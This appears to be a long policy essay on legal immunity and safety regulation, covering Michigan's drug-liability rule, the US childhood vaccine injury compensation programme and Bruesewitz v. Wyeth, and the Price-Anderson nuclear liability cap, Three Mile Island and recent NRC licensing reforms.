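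Michigan's immunity rule is a weak natural experiment on whether lawsuits make drugs safer. Companies sell the same drug with the same label in every state, and Michigan has only about 3% of the American population. Immunity there left about 97% of a company's potential customers free to sue, so the company's reasons for care hardly changed. Even if Michigan's patients suffered no more drug injuries than other Americans, we could infer almost nothing about what would happen if the whole country adopted the rule.

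The experiment is more informative about compensation and investment. Injured residents lost their claims without getting a compensation fund like the one Congress set up for childhood vaccines. Supporters had hoped the law would attract drug companies, but Pfizer announced in 2007 that it would close its large research centre in Ann Arbor. Pfizer was cutting jobs across the country at the time, and a company gains little from putting its laboratories in a state with immunity, because the protection depends on where patients sue.

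Michigan's law made an exception to immunity for companies that had deceived the FDA to win or keep approval. But in 2001 the Supreme Court had ruled, in a case about bone screws, that states cannot punish companies for defrauding the FDA, because policing that fraud is the agency's job. A federal appeals court applied this ruling to Michigan in 2004 and held that patients could use the exception only if the federal government had found fraud. Another appeals court disagreed, and in 2008 the Supreme Court split four to four, leaving the conflict unresolved. The immunity was based on the assumption that companies had told the FDA the truth. Discovery is one of the main ways of finding out when they have not, but where the stricter reading applied, patients who suspected that a company had hidden data could not use it to prove their case.

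## Childhood vaccines: when lawsuits threatened the supply

In 1986, nine years before Michigan gave drug companies immunity, Congress limited lawsuits against makers of childhood vaccines but also created no-fault compensation, which pays injured people from a fund without requiring proof that anyone did wrong. Congress acted because lawsuits over one vaccine had driven most of that vaccine's American manufacturers out of the market. Later research found little support for the most serious injuries alleged in those lawsuits.

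### The pertussis suits

Pertussis, or whooping cough, is a bacterial infection that is most dangerous to babies. From the 1940s, American children received a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis, known as DTP. The pertussis part was made of whole killed bacteria, which often caused fever and occasionally brief convulsions. In the 1970s British doctors reported brain damage in vaccinated children, and in 1981 a large British study estimated that the vaccine caused lasting damage about once in 310,000 doses. A television documentary brought the claim to American parents the following year.

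*Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), a later U.S. Supreme Court ruling on one of these injuries, reports that families filed only nine suits against DTP manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped selling the vaccine. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, and when it had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of vaccine. The California Supreme Court noted in a 1988 drug case that the price of a dose had risen from 11 cents in 1982 to $11.40 in 1986, and that $8 of this went into a reserve for liability.

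The British estimate of lasting damage rested on a handful of children, and an English judge who examined it at length in 1988 was not convinced. In 1991 the US Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, concluded that DTP might in rare cases cause a sudden brain illness, but that there was too little evidence to say whether it caused permanent damage. In 1994 it accepted that children who had such an illness within a week of the vaccine might go on to have lasting damage. A 2006 study of more than two million American children found no increase in brain illness after vaccination. That year Samuel Berkovic, an Australian neurologist, and his colleagues tested 14 patients whose brain damage had been blamed on a vaccine. Eleven had mutations in a gene that causes severe childhood epilepsy. Fever after the injection may have set off their first seizure, but they would probably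 have developed the disease anyway.

Juries in 1985 could not have had the genetic evidence. They saw a child who had been healthy and then became severely disabled soon after an injection, at an age when many brain disorders first show signs whether or not a baby is vaccinated.

### The 1986 Act

Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, an injured person must first petition the US Court of Federal Claims, normally within three years of the first symptom. The petition names the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) as the opposing party instead of the manufacturer. It must include medical records showing that the person received a covered vaccine and suffered a serious injury, usually one lasting more than six months. HHS doctors review the petition, and Justice Department lawyers represent the government. A special master, one of up to eight officials whom the court appoints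 for these cases, then decides the claim without a jury.

Many claims depend on the Vaccine Injury Table, a list in federal regulations of the injuries associated with each vaccine and how soon they must appear. The Vaccine Court's *Has a mRNA Influenza vaccine entered the NVICP?* (2026), a post on a specialist blog, gives the examples of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, within four hours and encephalopathy, a brain disorder, within 72 hours. If an injury fits the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. If it doesn't fit, the petitioner must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury, with a medical theory of how it could, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and plausible timing.

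A successful petitioner can recover medical expenses, lost wages and lawyers' fees, along with up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The payment for a death is $250,000. The programme also pays the lawyers in losing cases if the claim had a reasonable basis and the petitioner brought it in good faith, so people with doubtful but honest claims can find a lawyer.

The money comes from an excise tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, so the tax on a combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is $2.25. HRSA (2025), the health agency that runs the programme, lists three conditions that must be met before a new vaccine is covered. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) must recommend it for routine use in children or pregnant women, Congress must approve the tax, and HHS must add the vaccine by regulation.

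Petitioners keep a limited right to sue the manufacturer. They can reject the court's judgment, whatever it awards, or withdraw the petition if the special master has not decided it within 240 days. They can then claim in an ordinary court that a batch was defective or that the company gave doctors inadequate warnings. But if the company followed FDA rules, the law presumes that its warnings were proper and generally rules out punitive damages, unless the company had withheld information. Such suits rarely succeed. In March 2025 a federal judge in North Carolina ruled for Merck in more than 200 suits over warnings for its human papillomavirus vaccine, holding that federal law preempted the claims.

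### *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*

The Act left unclear whether families could also sue over a vaccine's design. Hannah Bruesewitz received a DTP injection in 1992, at six months old, and began having seizures within a day. She has needed constant care since. Her parents filed a petition in 1995, a month after HHS had removed her seizure disorder from the table, according to the Federalist Society, and the special master denied it. They then sued Lederle's successor, Wyeth, arguing that the company should have developed a safer vaccine. Since 1981, Japan had been using one made from purified parts of the bacterium.

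The Act protects a manufacturer if the side effects "were unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and carried proper warnings. The Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that this bars all claims that a vaccine was defectively designed. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that a different design could always have avoided a side effect, so "unavoidable" would mean nothing if juries could consider alternative designs. The Act mentions only preparation and warnings, and he concluded that Congress had left design to the FDA and other health agencies.

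Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, replied that Congress had borrowed the word from existing tort law, which required a company to show that no safer design was feasible. She warned that after the ruling nobody would make manufacturers improve vaccines already on the market. FDA approval only partly solves this problem, because the FDA can approve a vaccine as safe enough even when a safer one is possible.

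### What the programme has paid

People filed 30,096 petitions from 1988 to August 2026 (HRSA, 2026). The programme dismissed 13,360 of them and paid about $5.6 billion in compensation on 13,310 others. More than 5,000 of the dismissed petitions alleged that vaccines had caused autism. Special masters rejected test cases of this claim in 2009 and 2010. Before the Act, families could have taken the same claims to juries across the country, as they did with DTP.

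HRSA also reports that about one person received compensation for every million doses distributed from 2006 to 2024, but its figures of 11,050 awards and just over five billion doses give about two per million. Either number is a poor measure of how often vaccines cause harm, because some injured people never file and many awards are settlements in which nobody decides whether the vaccine caused the injury.

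Settlements have become common. *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025) covers June 2024 to November 2025, when 1,452 of the 1,713 petitions decided (85%) led to compensation. HHS conceded 592 of the compensated petitions and settled another 691 without conceding them. The programme was built for children, but adults filed about 94% of new petitions, many of them over shoulder injuries from the injection itself.

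### When liability drives out something worth having

Lawsuits can drive a vaccine off the market even when it is worth having, because much of its benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. A toddler vaccinated against whooping cough is less likely to infect a newborn sister who is too young for the injection, but their parents pay only for the toddler's. With other products, if a company leaves the market because lawsuits force it to pay for the harm it does, this may be the right result, since a product that cannot cover the cost of its injuries may not be worth having.

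Suppose a vaccine is worth $100 million a year to society after production costs, but its manufacturer can capture only $30 million of that. The vaccine also causes $40 million a year of unavoidable harm. Society still gains $60 million a year, but under strict liability the manufacturer loses $10 million and stops production. Under negligence, the manufacturer would pay nothing because it could not have prevented the harm, so it would keep producing the vaccine. Negligence therefore keeps the vaccine in production as long as courts correctly recognise when a manufacturer has been careful.

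Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, examined what happens when they do not. In their model, some firms are safe, and extra precautions would achieve nothing. Others are unsafe, and precautions would be worth their cost. After an accident the court can see whether the firm took precautions, but it sometimes misjudges whether the firm needed them. Let b be the activity's value to society before counting accidents, and e the part of this value that the firm cannot capture. Let p be the probability of an accident, m the chance that a court mistakes a safe firm for an unsafe one, and D the damages. A safe firm that takes no precautions will operate only if

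b − e ≥ p·m·D

For example, take a safe product worth $100 million a year, of which the firm captures $5 million. It has a 1% chance each year of causing $3 billion of harm, so society expects to lose $30 million from accidents and is still $70 million better off with the product. If courts award the full harm and wrongly blame a safe firm one time in five, the firm expects to pay $6 million a year and leaves the market. It could avoid liability by taking the needless precaution, but if that costs $10 million it is no help. (These figures are invented.)

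A regulator can keep the firm in business by examining the product beforehand and declaring it safe. A finding that protects the firm from later damages is called a safe harbour. But regulators make mistakes too, and an unsafe firm that they wrongly classify as safe then has no reason to take care.

Whether firms that comply should get full immunity depends on how bad that mistake would be. Suppose an unsafe version of the product has a 2% chance of an accident, which makes its expected harm $60 million. The product is still worth more than that, so in the model full immunity is best if the regulator's classification is useful at all. If the product were worth only $50 million, an unsafe version would do more harm than good, and the best policy would keep some damages against firms that comply, low enough for safe firms to stay in the market.

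The result depends on several assumptions. If firms capture the whole benefit of what they do, courts can achieve the ideal outcome without regulation. Replacing courts with a regulator helps only if the regulator makes fewer mistakes than the courts. The model also rules out subsidies, although the federal government buys about half of all childhood vaccines and could pay manufacturers enough to cover their liability. Lederle's price of $11.40 suggests that buyers were already covering at least part of that liability by 1986. The model also leaves out firms that cannot pay damages and regulators with bad incentives.

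The model fits the DTP suits imperfectly, because it assumes that courts misjudge only whether the firm needed to take more care, while the DTP suits often depended on whether the vaccine had caused the injury at all. Mistakes about causation affect a manufacturer in the same way, but they can be far more expensive because they make it pay for illnesses that would have occurred without its product.

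Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that full immunity might be justified for vaccines and treatments for the terminally ill, but not for aircraft maintenance, and conclude that "preemption should be quite rare". Their condition for immunity is harder to meet as the possible harm grows. If an accident in the example cost $6 billion, a careless firm would do $120 million of expected harm for $100 million of benefit, and full immunity would no longer be justified. The model therefore gives little support to immunity for activities that could cause a catastrophe, unless their benefits are enormous or careless operators are very unlikely to cause one.

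### Safety, delay and the value of awards

The main objection to the Act is that it gives manufacturers less reason to make vaccines safer. American babies began routinely receiving the purified pertussis vaccine only in the 1990s, long after Japanese children. The original excise tax was more closely tied to risk, at $4.56 for a dose of DTP and 29 cents for polio vaccine. In 1997 Congress replaced it with the flat rate, which gives no advantage to a safer product.

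Regulators can supply some of the missing pressure. In 1999, reports to a federal monitoring system linked a new rotavirus vaccine to a dangerous bowel obstruction in babies, and the manufacturer withdrew it about a year after approval. Juries see only the injured child, so they might also have pushed manufacturers the wrong way on pertussis vaccine, toward the purified version, which causes fewer fevers but protects for less time. That shorter protection has contributed to the return of whooping cough.

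Congress wanted the programme to be quicker and less hostile than a lawsuit. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that most claims filed since 1999 had taken several years. The Act still allows no more than eight special masters, as it did in the 1980s, although the programme now covers many more vaccines. Claims outside the table often become contests between medical experts, with government lawyers opposing the claim. When HHS narrowed the table in 1995 to match the evidence on DTP, it also removed the easiest route to payment for families like Hannah's.

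The $250,000 limits have not changed since 1986, while consumer prices have roughly tripled. The payment for a death would have to be about $750,000 to keep its original value. Raising it would not make manufacturers more careful, because the fund pays it, but it would restore the value of what families were promised in return for giving up much of their right to sue.

Compensation for injuries from COVID-19 vaccines is much harder to obtain. Those claims go to a separate programme for emergency products, which holds no court hearings and does not pay for lawyers. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) shows that by June 2026 the programme had decided 8,004 claims and paid 90.

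### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group before becoming health secretary in 2025, has called the compensation programme "very heartless" and promised to fix it. In January 2026 he removed at least four of the nine members of the commission that advises him on the programme, according to *RFK Jr. Revamps Commission That Advises on Vaccine Injury Program* in The Defender, which is published by the group he founded.

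Kennedy's greatest power over the programme is his ability to revise the Vaccine Injury Table by regulation. The Defender's *Lawyers Threaten to Sue HHS Unless RFK Jr. Amends Vaccine Injury Table* reports that he has suggested adding symptoms associated with autism, and that a group of lawyers petitioned him in March 2026 to add other injuries. A longer table could speed up payment for real injuries that are hard to prove. But if it included conditions that vaccines do not cause, the fund would face the same mistaken claims that manufacturers faced in the 1980s, and the law would now presume that the vaccine was the cause.

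The CDC also stopped recommending several vaccines for all children in January, including those against flu and rotavirus. In March a federal court blocked key parts of the changes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*, and the government's appeal was still pending in November. In October HHS opened a clinic to study people who report health problems after vaccination.

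Mishler (2026), in *Sens. Paul, Lee Target Federal Vaccine Injury Program*, describes a more radical proposal in Congress, a bill from the Republican senators Rand Paul and Mike Lee that would let people sue vaccine manufacturers without filing a petition first and would remove the special protection for COVID-19 vaccines. Paul says the present rules leave many injured people "without real justice". Senator Ron Johnson, who supports ending the general immunity, told The Defender in *Rand Paul Introduces Bill to End Liability Shield for Vaccine Manufacturers* that the immunity made sense in 1986, when the country risked having no manufacturers left. Vaccines have since become a much larger and more profitable business, so companies could bear more litigation than Lederle could. But only two companies supply the United States with pertussis vaccine for babies, and if one left, the other might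 not be able to make up the shortage quickly.

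## US nuclear power: licences, insurance and a cap on liability

Congress protected vaccine manufacturers only after lawsuits had driven most of them out of one market, but it protected the nuclear industry in 1957, before the country had a large commercial reactor. The Price-Anderson Act, passed that year, requires reactor owners to insure against accidents and limits their liability. Safety is mainly the job of a federal regulator, which must give permission before a company builds or runs a reactor. That regulator was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over.

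### An accident too large to insure

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 first allowed private companies to own reactors, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both promote and regulate the industry. In 1957 the AEC published WASH-740, a study that estimated the effects of a severe accident at a hypothetical plant. According to Time, the accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause about $7 billion of property damage. Insurers had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million of cover. By forming pools, they were able to offer $60 million to $65 million for each reactor site, less than 1% of the property damage in the study.

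Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* reports that a 1965 update put the worst case at 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of damage, but that the study had no proper calculation of how likely such an accident was. Without that probability, an insurer could not work out what premium to charge, even though it knew how much it might lose.

According to an official history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Francis McCune of General Electric warned Congress in 1954 that an accident could cost more than any contractor or insurer owned. In March 1956 several utilities said they would not start building without protection against liability. Consolidated Edison said it would build its planned reactor near New York City but would not fuel it without that protection.

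Shavell's example of the judgment-proof utility implies the opposite, that a company will build because its losses are limited. But the firm in his example cares only about its average costs. General Electric's managers had a large company to lose, and nobody expected quick profits from reactors, so even a remote chance of ruin was a reason to stay out. They also had a reason to exaggerate, since they were asking for a benefit. Consolidated Edison had told Congress in 1955 that the lack of insurance would not delay its plans, and it changed its position only after two congressmen introduced bills to protect the industry.

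The insurers wanted strict regulation. Executives who studied the AEC's records in 1955 said reactors would become insurable only if the agency kept its committee of outside safety experts and made strict standards a condition of every licence.

Nobody had a sound basis for the size of the cap. The AEC's staff wanted the government to cover all damage above the private insurance, because any ceiling would be arbitrary and might leave victims without full compensation. James Ramey, a congressional aide, suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion. Senator Clinton Anderson, a former insurance executive, accepted the figure because he doubted that Congress would approve an unlimited commitment. An AEC commissioner's damage estimates seemed to support that figure, but the agency then revised them, and the new estimates implied that a reactor the size of one planned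 for Dresden, Illinois, could do up to $900 million of damage. The limit stayed at $500 million of government money on top of the private insurance.

Representative Chet Holifield dissented. He thought the bill would encourage companies to take undue risks with public safety, and he pointed out that "hardheaded insurance companies" would not cover a reactor in full. He wanted the government to build the first reactors itself, at isolated sites. A partisan quarrel over a related plan stalled the bill in 1956, and Congress passed it the following year.

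### Permission to build and permission to operate

Under the traditional procedure, a company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) twice. It first applies for a construction permit, and the NRC reviews its safety analyses and the site's earthquake risk, weather, geology and water. When the plant is nearly finished, the company applies for an operating licence. The construction permit does not guarantee that it will get one (Nuclear News, *NRC news*, 2026). Since 1989 companies have been able to apply instead for a combined licence, which settles most safety questions before they spend billions on construction.

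The early case of Fermi 1 shows the risk of leaving those questions until later. In 1955 the AEC's outside experts reviewed plans to build this reactor, a new type called a fast breeder, 29 miles from Detroit. They said experiments had to confirm the company's safety calculations before anyone could recommend running it so close to a city. That November the core of a small experimental breeder in Idaho partly melted during a test. The AEC nevertheless approved construction of Fermi 1 in 1956 and left the open questions for the operating stage, when it would be harder to refuse a company that had already paid for the plant. The reactor started up in 1963. Some of its fuel melted in 1966, though little radiation escaped.

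NRC reviewers test a design against a list of design-basis accidents, such as a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. For each accident, the applicant must show that radiation outside the plant would stay below a set limit, even if an important safety component also failed. The NRC also requires defence in depth, meaning several separate layers of protection, so that a single failure cannot cause a large release. Metal tubes seal the fuel, a thick steel vessel holds the fuel and cooling water, and a strong containment building encloses the vessel. Important pumps and generators have backups, and local authorities have evacuation plans.

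Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely these protections are to fail together. In an invented example, a plant loses outside power once in 20 years and has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If their failures are independent, the plant will lose all power about once in 50,000 years. But if a flood or a maintenance mistake also disables both generators one time in 500, the plant will lose all power about once in 8,000 years. Most of the danger then comes from the shared cause, which an engineer checking one generator at a time could easily miss. The older licensing rules use this method mainly as a supplement, while a new set completed in March 2026 makes it central (Campbell 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*).

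Once a plant is running, NRC inspectors work there full time. The agency can fine the owner, order changes or shut the plant. In 1987 it shut Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, for about two years after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Even the threat of closure gives owners a strong reason to comply, because a 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 a megawatt-hour loses almost $1 million in revenue each day it is idle.

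### How the money adds up

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of insurance. Each site carries $500 million of private liability cover. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. A 5% surcharge can raise this to $165.9 million.

| Source of money | Calculation | Amount |
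|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | | $0.50 billion |
| Charge on every reactor | 95 × $158.0 million | $15.01 billion |
| Surcharge | 95 × $7.9 million | $0.75 billion |
| Total | | about $16.3 billion |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, dated July 2025, gives the same amounts. It lists 94 of the reactors as operating and the other as a closed unit in California that still contributes. The private cover rose at the start of 2024 from $450 million, according to the American Nuclear Society.

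Owners contribute nothing to the second layer until an accident happens. They then pay at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so victims of the largest accident the scheme covers could wait more than six years for the last of the money. Owners owe nothing above the limit. Congress would decide whether to provide further compensation, and the Act does not specify a source for that money. Japan, by contrast, sets no limit on an operator's liability.

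The limit has grown faster than inflation. Consumer prices have risen about elevenfold since 1957, so the original $560 million would be worth about $6.4 billion today, and the $7 billion of damage estimated in WASH-740 would be about $80 billion. The scheme would have covered 8% of that damage in 1957 and would cover about 20% now. But today's reactors are several times larger than the one in the study, so the worst-case damage could also be larger.

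Some of the newest designs have much less cover because reactors under 100 megawatts are exempt from the shared layer. The company NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors in one pool of water. With all six, the plant could produce 462 megawatts but would need only one insurance policy of up to $74 million. The government would pay for further damage up to a total of $560 million, the same limit as in 1957. Small reactors may be safer, but the exemption depends on the size of each reactor, even when several stand side by side.

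### Who pays, and who has a reason to be careful

Price-Anderson makes reactor owners cover the cost of an accident, even if a supplier's faulty part caused it. In many other countries, victims can sue only the operator. Americans can still sue a supplier, but the owners' insurance and the shared layer pay the damages. Victims therefore don't have to work out which of dozens of companies was at fault, and suppliers don't each need their own insurance against a catastrophe. But a supplier has little to fear from victims' lawsuits if it makes a dangerous mistake, so the owner and the NRC have to check its work.

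Owners must also give up most of their legal defences after a severe release, which the law calls an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. They cannot argue, for example, that they took reasonable care. This is close to strict liability, though victims must still prove that the radiation caused their injuries.

Sharing the cost weakens the deterrent. If one reactor caused $16.3 billion of damage, its owner would contribute $165.9 million to the shared layer, about 1% of the total and the same amount as the owner of any other reactor. The owner would also lose the plant, which gives it a much stronger reason for care than its liability to the public does. That reason is strongest for accidents that wreck the reactor, and it doesn't make an owner spend more on evacuation plans or a remote site, which protect only the neighbours.

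Insurers inspect plants as well. One pool, American Nuclear Insurers, provides all the private liability insurance, and a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers damage to the plants. Both send engineers to look for hazards and can charge badly run plants more. Because the NRC requires insurance, an insurer could close a plant by refusing to cover it. Some writers on AI propose a similar arrangement for developers.

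But the liability premium averages only about $1.5 million a year per site, roughly a day and a half of revenue for the reactor in the earlier example. Doubling it would cost an owner less than a short shutdown. The premium is also a poor measure of the true risk. Owners of the 54 sites together pay about $81 million a year, enough to fund a full $500 million claim about every six years, yet no American accident has ever exhausted a site's policy. Owners get part of their premiums back if claims stay low, but insurers still seem to base the price more on fear of a rare disaster than on past accidents.

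### Three Mile Island

The scheme's largest test came on 28 March 1979 at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to one reactor's steam generators stopped, and a valve opened to relieve the rising pressure, then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling because they believed the reactor had too much water. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and later studies found that people nearby had received very small doses of radiation.

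Insurers had $140 million available and were ready to pay by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Their adjusters advanced living expenses to these families, some of whom returned what they had not spent. The adjusters also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and the insurers later settled a class action over economic losses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the total paid at about $71 million, including legal costs. Tort claimants are rarely paid so quickly, but the accident did little damage outside the plant and used only about half of the first layer of insurance.

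People who blamed later illnesses on the accident did much worse. The NRC decided that the release was too small to count as an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the owners kept their defences. About 2,000 residents sued, but the courts found too little evidence that they had received harmful doses. The litigation ended in 2003. Like lung cancer in asbestos cases, the illnesses had other possible causes, but here the plaintiffs also could not show much exposure.

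President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission to investigate, led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The commission found that the plant's equipment would have kept the accident minor if people had not interfered, but it did not put most of the blame on the operators. Their training was poor, their instructions were confusing, and dozens of alarms had gone off at once in the control room. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut off the cooling water. Engineers who understood the danger had warned their managers, but nobody had told the staff at Three Mile Island.

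The commission also severely criticised the NRC for concentrating on dramatic design-basis accidents, such as the largest possible pipe break, and assuming that smaller failures would be easier to handle. The agency had paid more attention to licensing new plants than to overseeing those already running. The AEC had neglected operators' competence from the start. In 1954 it asked Congress not to make it license individual operators, arguing that companies should be responsible for their own staff, but members of Congress insisted. Operators' training was still inadequate in 1979, though every operator had a licence by then.

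Within the year, the industry founded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Teams that include staff from other plants visit each site about every two years. INPO grades the plant confidentially and shares the results with the industry's chief executives and the property insurer. Each owner has a reason to care how the others perform, because all would have to contribute after a large accident. But in 1979 the shared charge was only $5 million a reactor, so the owners probably worried more that a second accident would close the whole industry.

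INPO has useful expertise but cannot shut down a plant. It criticised Peach Bottom repeatedly before 1987, but the management changed only after the NRC shut the plant down. Peer inspection may work best when backed by a regulator with more power.

### *Duke Power* and *Silkwood*

Residents near two plants that Duke Power was building in North and South Carolina challenged the cap, and in 1977 a federal trial court ruled in their favour (Environmental Law Reporter, *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*, 1977). The judge held that the cap allowed an accident to destroy people's property without compensation, and that it was irrational to make a few citizens bear the cost of a national energy policy.

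The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978). The justices thought Congress could reasonably limit liability to encourage the industry, since experts considered an accident above the limit very unlikely and Congress had promised to act if one occurred. They also thought the Act gave victims a fair substitute for the right to sue without limit, because it guaranteed them a large sum and removed the owners' defences. According to the opinion, the $560 million would then have come from the owners of 63 plants ($315 million), private insurance ($140 million) and the government ($105 million).

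Unlimited liability would have protected the residents less than it seems to, because a utility that had just lost its reactor might well go bankrupt. Environmental Law Reporter (1987) points out that in a bankruptcy without Price-Anderson, victims would have only the private insurance, which at the time was at most $160 million. Public interest groups supported the Act for this reason, although they wanted a higher limit.

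To hear the case, the justices had to find that the cap had already harmed the residents, although no accident had happened. They accepted that the plants would probably not have been built without the cap, and that the plants would warm nearby lakes and release small amounts of radiation. The residents could sue only because the courts believed the industry's claim that it needed the cap. Environmental Law Reporter's *Judges as Statesmen* (1978) says the justices got past the usual barriers to hearing a case in order to uphold the Act.

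*Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) concerned an Oklahoma factory that made plutonium fuel. Karen Silkwood worked in the factory's laboratory. In November 1974, plutonium contaminated her and her apartment. She died in a car crash days later. Her father sued Kerr-McGee on behalf of her estate, and a jury awarded $505,000 in compensatory damages and $10 million in punitive damages.

The Supreme Court had ruled in 1983 that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. Kerr-McGee argued that a state jury therefore could not punish it, particularly since federal inspectors had found that it mostly followed the rules. The Court rejected this argument five to four. The majority reasoned that Congress had passed Price-Anderson assuming that victims could sue under state law, and had shown no intention of excluding punitive damages. The dissenters replied that a company can avoid such damages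 only by being safer than the NRC requires, so a jury that awards them is setting its own safety standard. The two sides later settled for $1.38 million.

Congress and the courts have since narrowed the protection *Silkwood* offers. In 1988 Congress barred punitive damages where the federal government would have to pay an owner's liability. It also gave federal courts jurisdiction over all suits about nuclear accidents, and appeals courts have generally held that an owner owes the public only the care that federal radiation limits require. An owner that stays within those limits is therefore usually not liable, whereas a brand-name drug company can lose a suit over a warning the FDA approved.

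### How large is the subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because owners pay nothing for protection against damage above the limit. The value of that protection depends on how often such accidents happen, which nobody knows well. Suppose an accident did $100 billion of damage and the scheme paid $16.3 billion. If each reactor has one such accident in 100,000 years, the protection is worth about $840,000 a year per reactor. If each has one in 10,000 years, it is worth about $8.4 million. The higher rate is roughly the world's record, counting Chernobyl and Fukushima as one accident each.

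Published estimates vary even more. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million a year per reactor under the 1988 limits. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000.

Even $8.4 million is only about a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour that a large reactor produces. The Congressional Research Service (2025), in figures updated in August 2026, puts the expected cost of power from a new nuclear plant at 8.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, including tax credits. The industry still considers the cap essential, which is odd if it is worth so little. Managers and investors probably fear a small chance of ruin far more than its average cost suggests, which was also the explanation in 1956.

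These estimates also compare the cap with full liability, which no owner could pay in full. After a severe accident, victims may receive more money under Price-Anderson than under ordinary tort law, because the other owners have to contribute.

### Did regulation stifle the industry?

In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to rewrite its rules. According to POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026), the order accuses the agency of "throttling nuclear power development". As evidence, the order says the government authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, but only two new ones have entered commercial operation since.

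The number of reactors built is a poor measure of what the NRC would allow. The Congressional Research Service's count implies that the agency licensed 14 reactors for construction and operation. Two are running, six no longer have licences, and six have valid licences but no announced plans to build. This contradicts a claim cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) that only two plants had won approval under the rules introduced in 1989.

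Cheap gas explains much of this. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2025) reports that companies had announced up to 30 new reactors by late 2008, then put most of them on hold when gas prices fell and limits on carbon emissions became less certain. Thirteen existing reactors closed between 2013 and 2022. Seven could not compete in their electricity markets, three needed expensive repairs, and three closed under agreements with states. All thirteen had years left on their licences, or their owners had obtained or planned to seek extensions.

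A defender of the order can reply that reactors lose to gas because regulation makes them expensive, but the evidence on construction costs only partly supports this. Jessica Lovering and colleagues found in 2016 that American costs were already rising steeply for reactors begun in the late 1960s, a decade before Three Mile Island. Costs in South Korea fell over time, although its regulator also licenses every reactor. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that factors such as labour supervision caused more than half of the increase in American costs between 1976 and 1987. They also found that safety rules accounted for only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings, which more than doubled between 1976 and 2017.

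Researchers cannot cleanly separate the causes of delays and higher costs. A new safety rule may force a builder to redo finished work, and the delay will appear in the accounts as a labour cost. Poor management can also cause delays. The two reactors completed in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 and the two abandoned in South Carolina in 2017 all went far over budget after the NRC had licensed them.

As with drugs, the victims of delay are hard to see. If a coal plant runs longer because a reactor wasn't built, the people who die from the coal smoke will not blame the NRC. This is a reason to license reactors faster, but it doesn't show which safety rules are unnecessary.

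### The 2026 rules

The order gave the NRC 18 months to complete its revision and 18 months to decide on each application for a new reactor. Congress had already moved in this direction with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which required more efficient reviews. The act also made the agency add "enabling" the use of nuclear energy to its mission statement, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *About the ADVANCE Act*. Congress had abolished the AEC partly because it combined promotion with safety in a similar way.

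By May 2026 the NRC had completed five of 27 planned rule changes and proposed seven more. It had 33 rulemakings of all kinds under way, compared with its usual three to six a year. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, denied that the agency was rushing but said some rules would miss the deadline. The largest change, completed in March, was Part 53, a licensing framework built around probabilistic risk assessment. It suits new kinds of reactor better than rules written for water-cooled ones, but it requires more judgment from the regulator because applicants propose their own measures of risk.

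Two later changes are meant to shorten reviews. A rule issued in October lets companies reuse test data from reactors that the energy and defence departments have overseen. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports objections that some of the data may be secret and that those departments accept different risks. The NRC replied that it would still review each application independently. Another rule sets a limit of 18, 12 or 6 months, depending on complexity, for hearings at which opponents challenge a licence. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026), such hearings had often taken years, and the NRC says the safety standards are unchanged.

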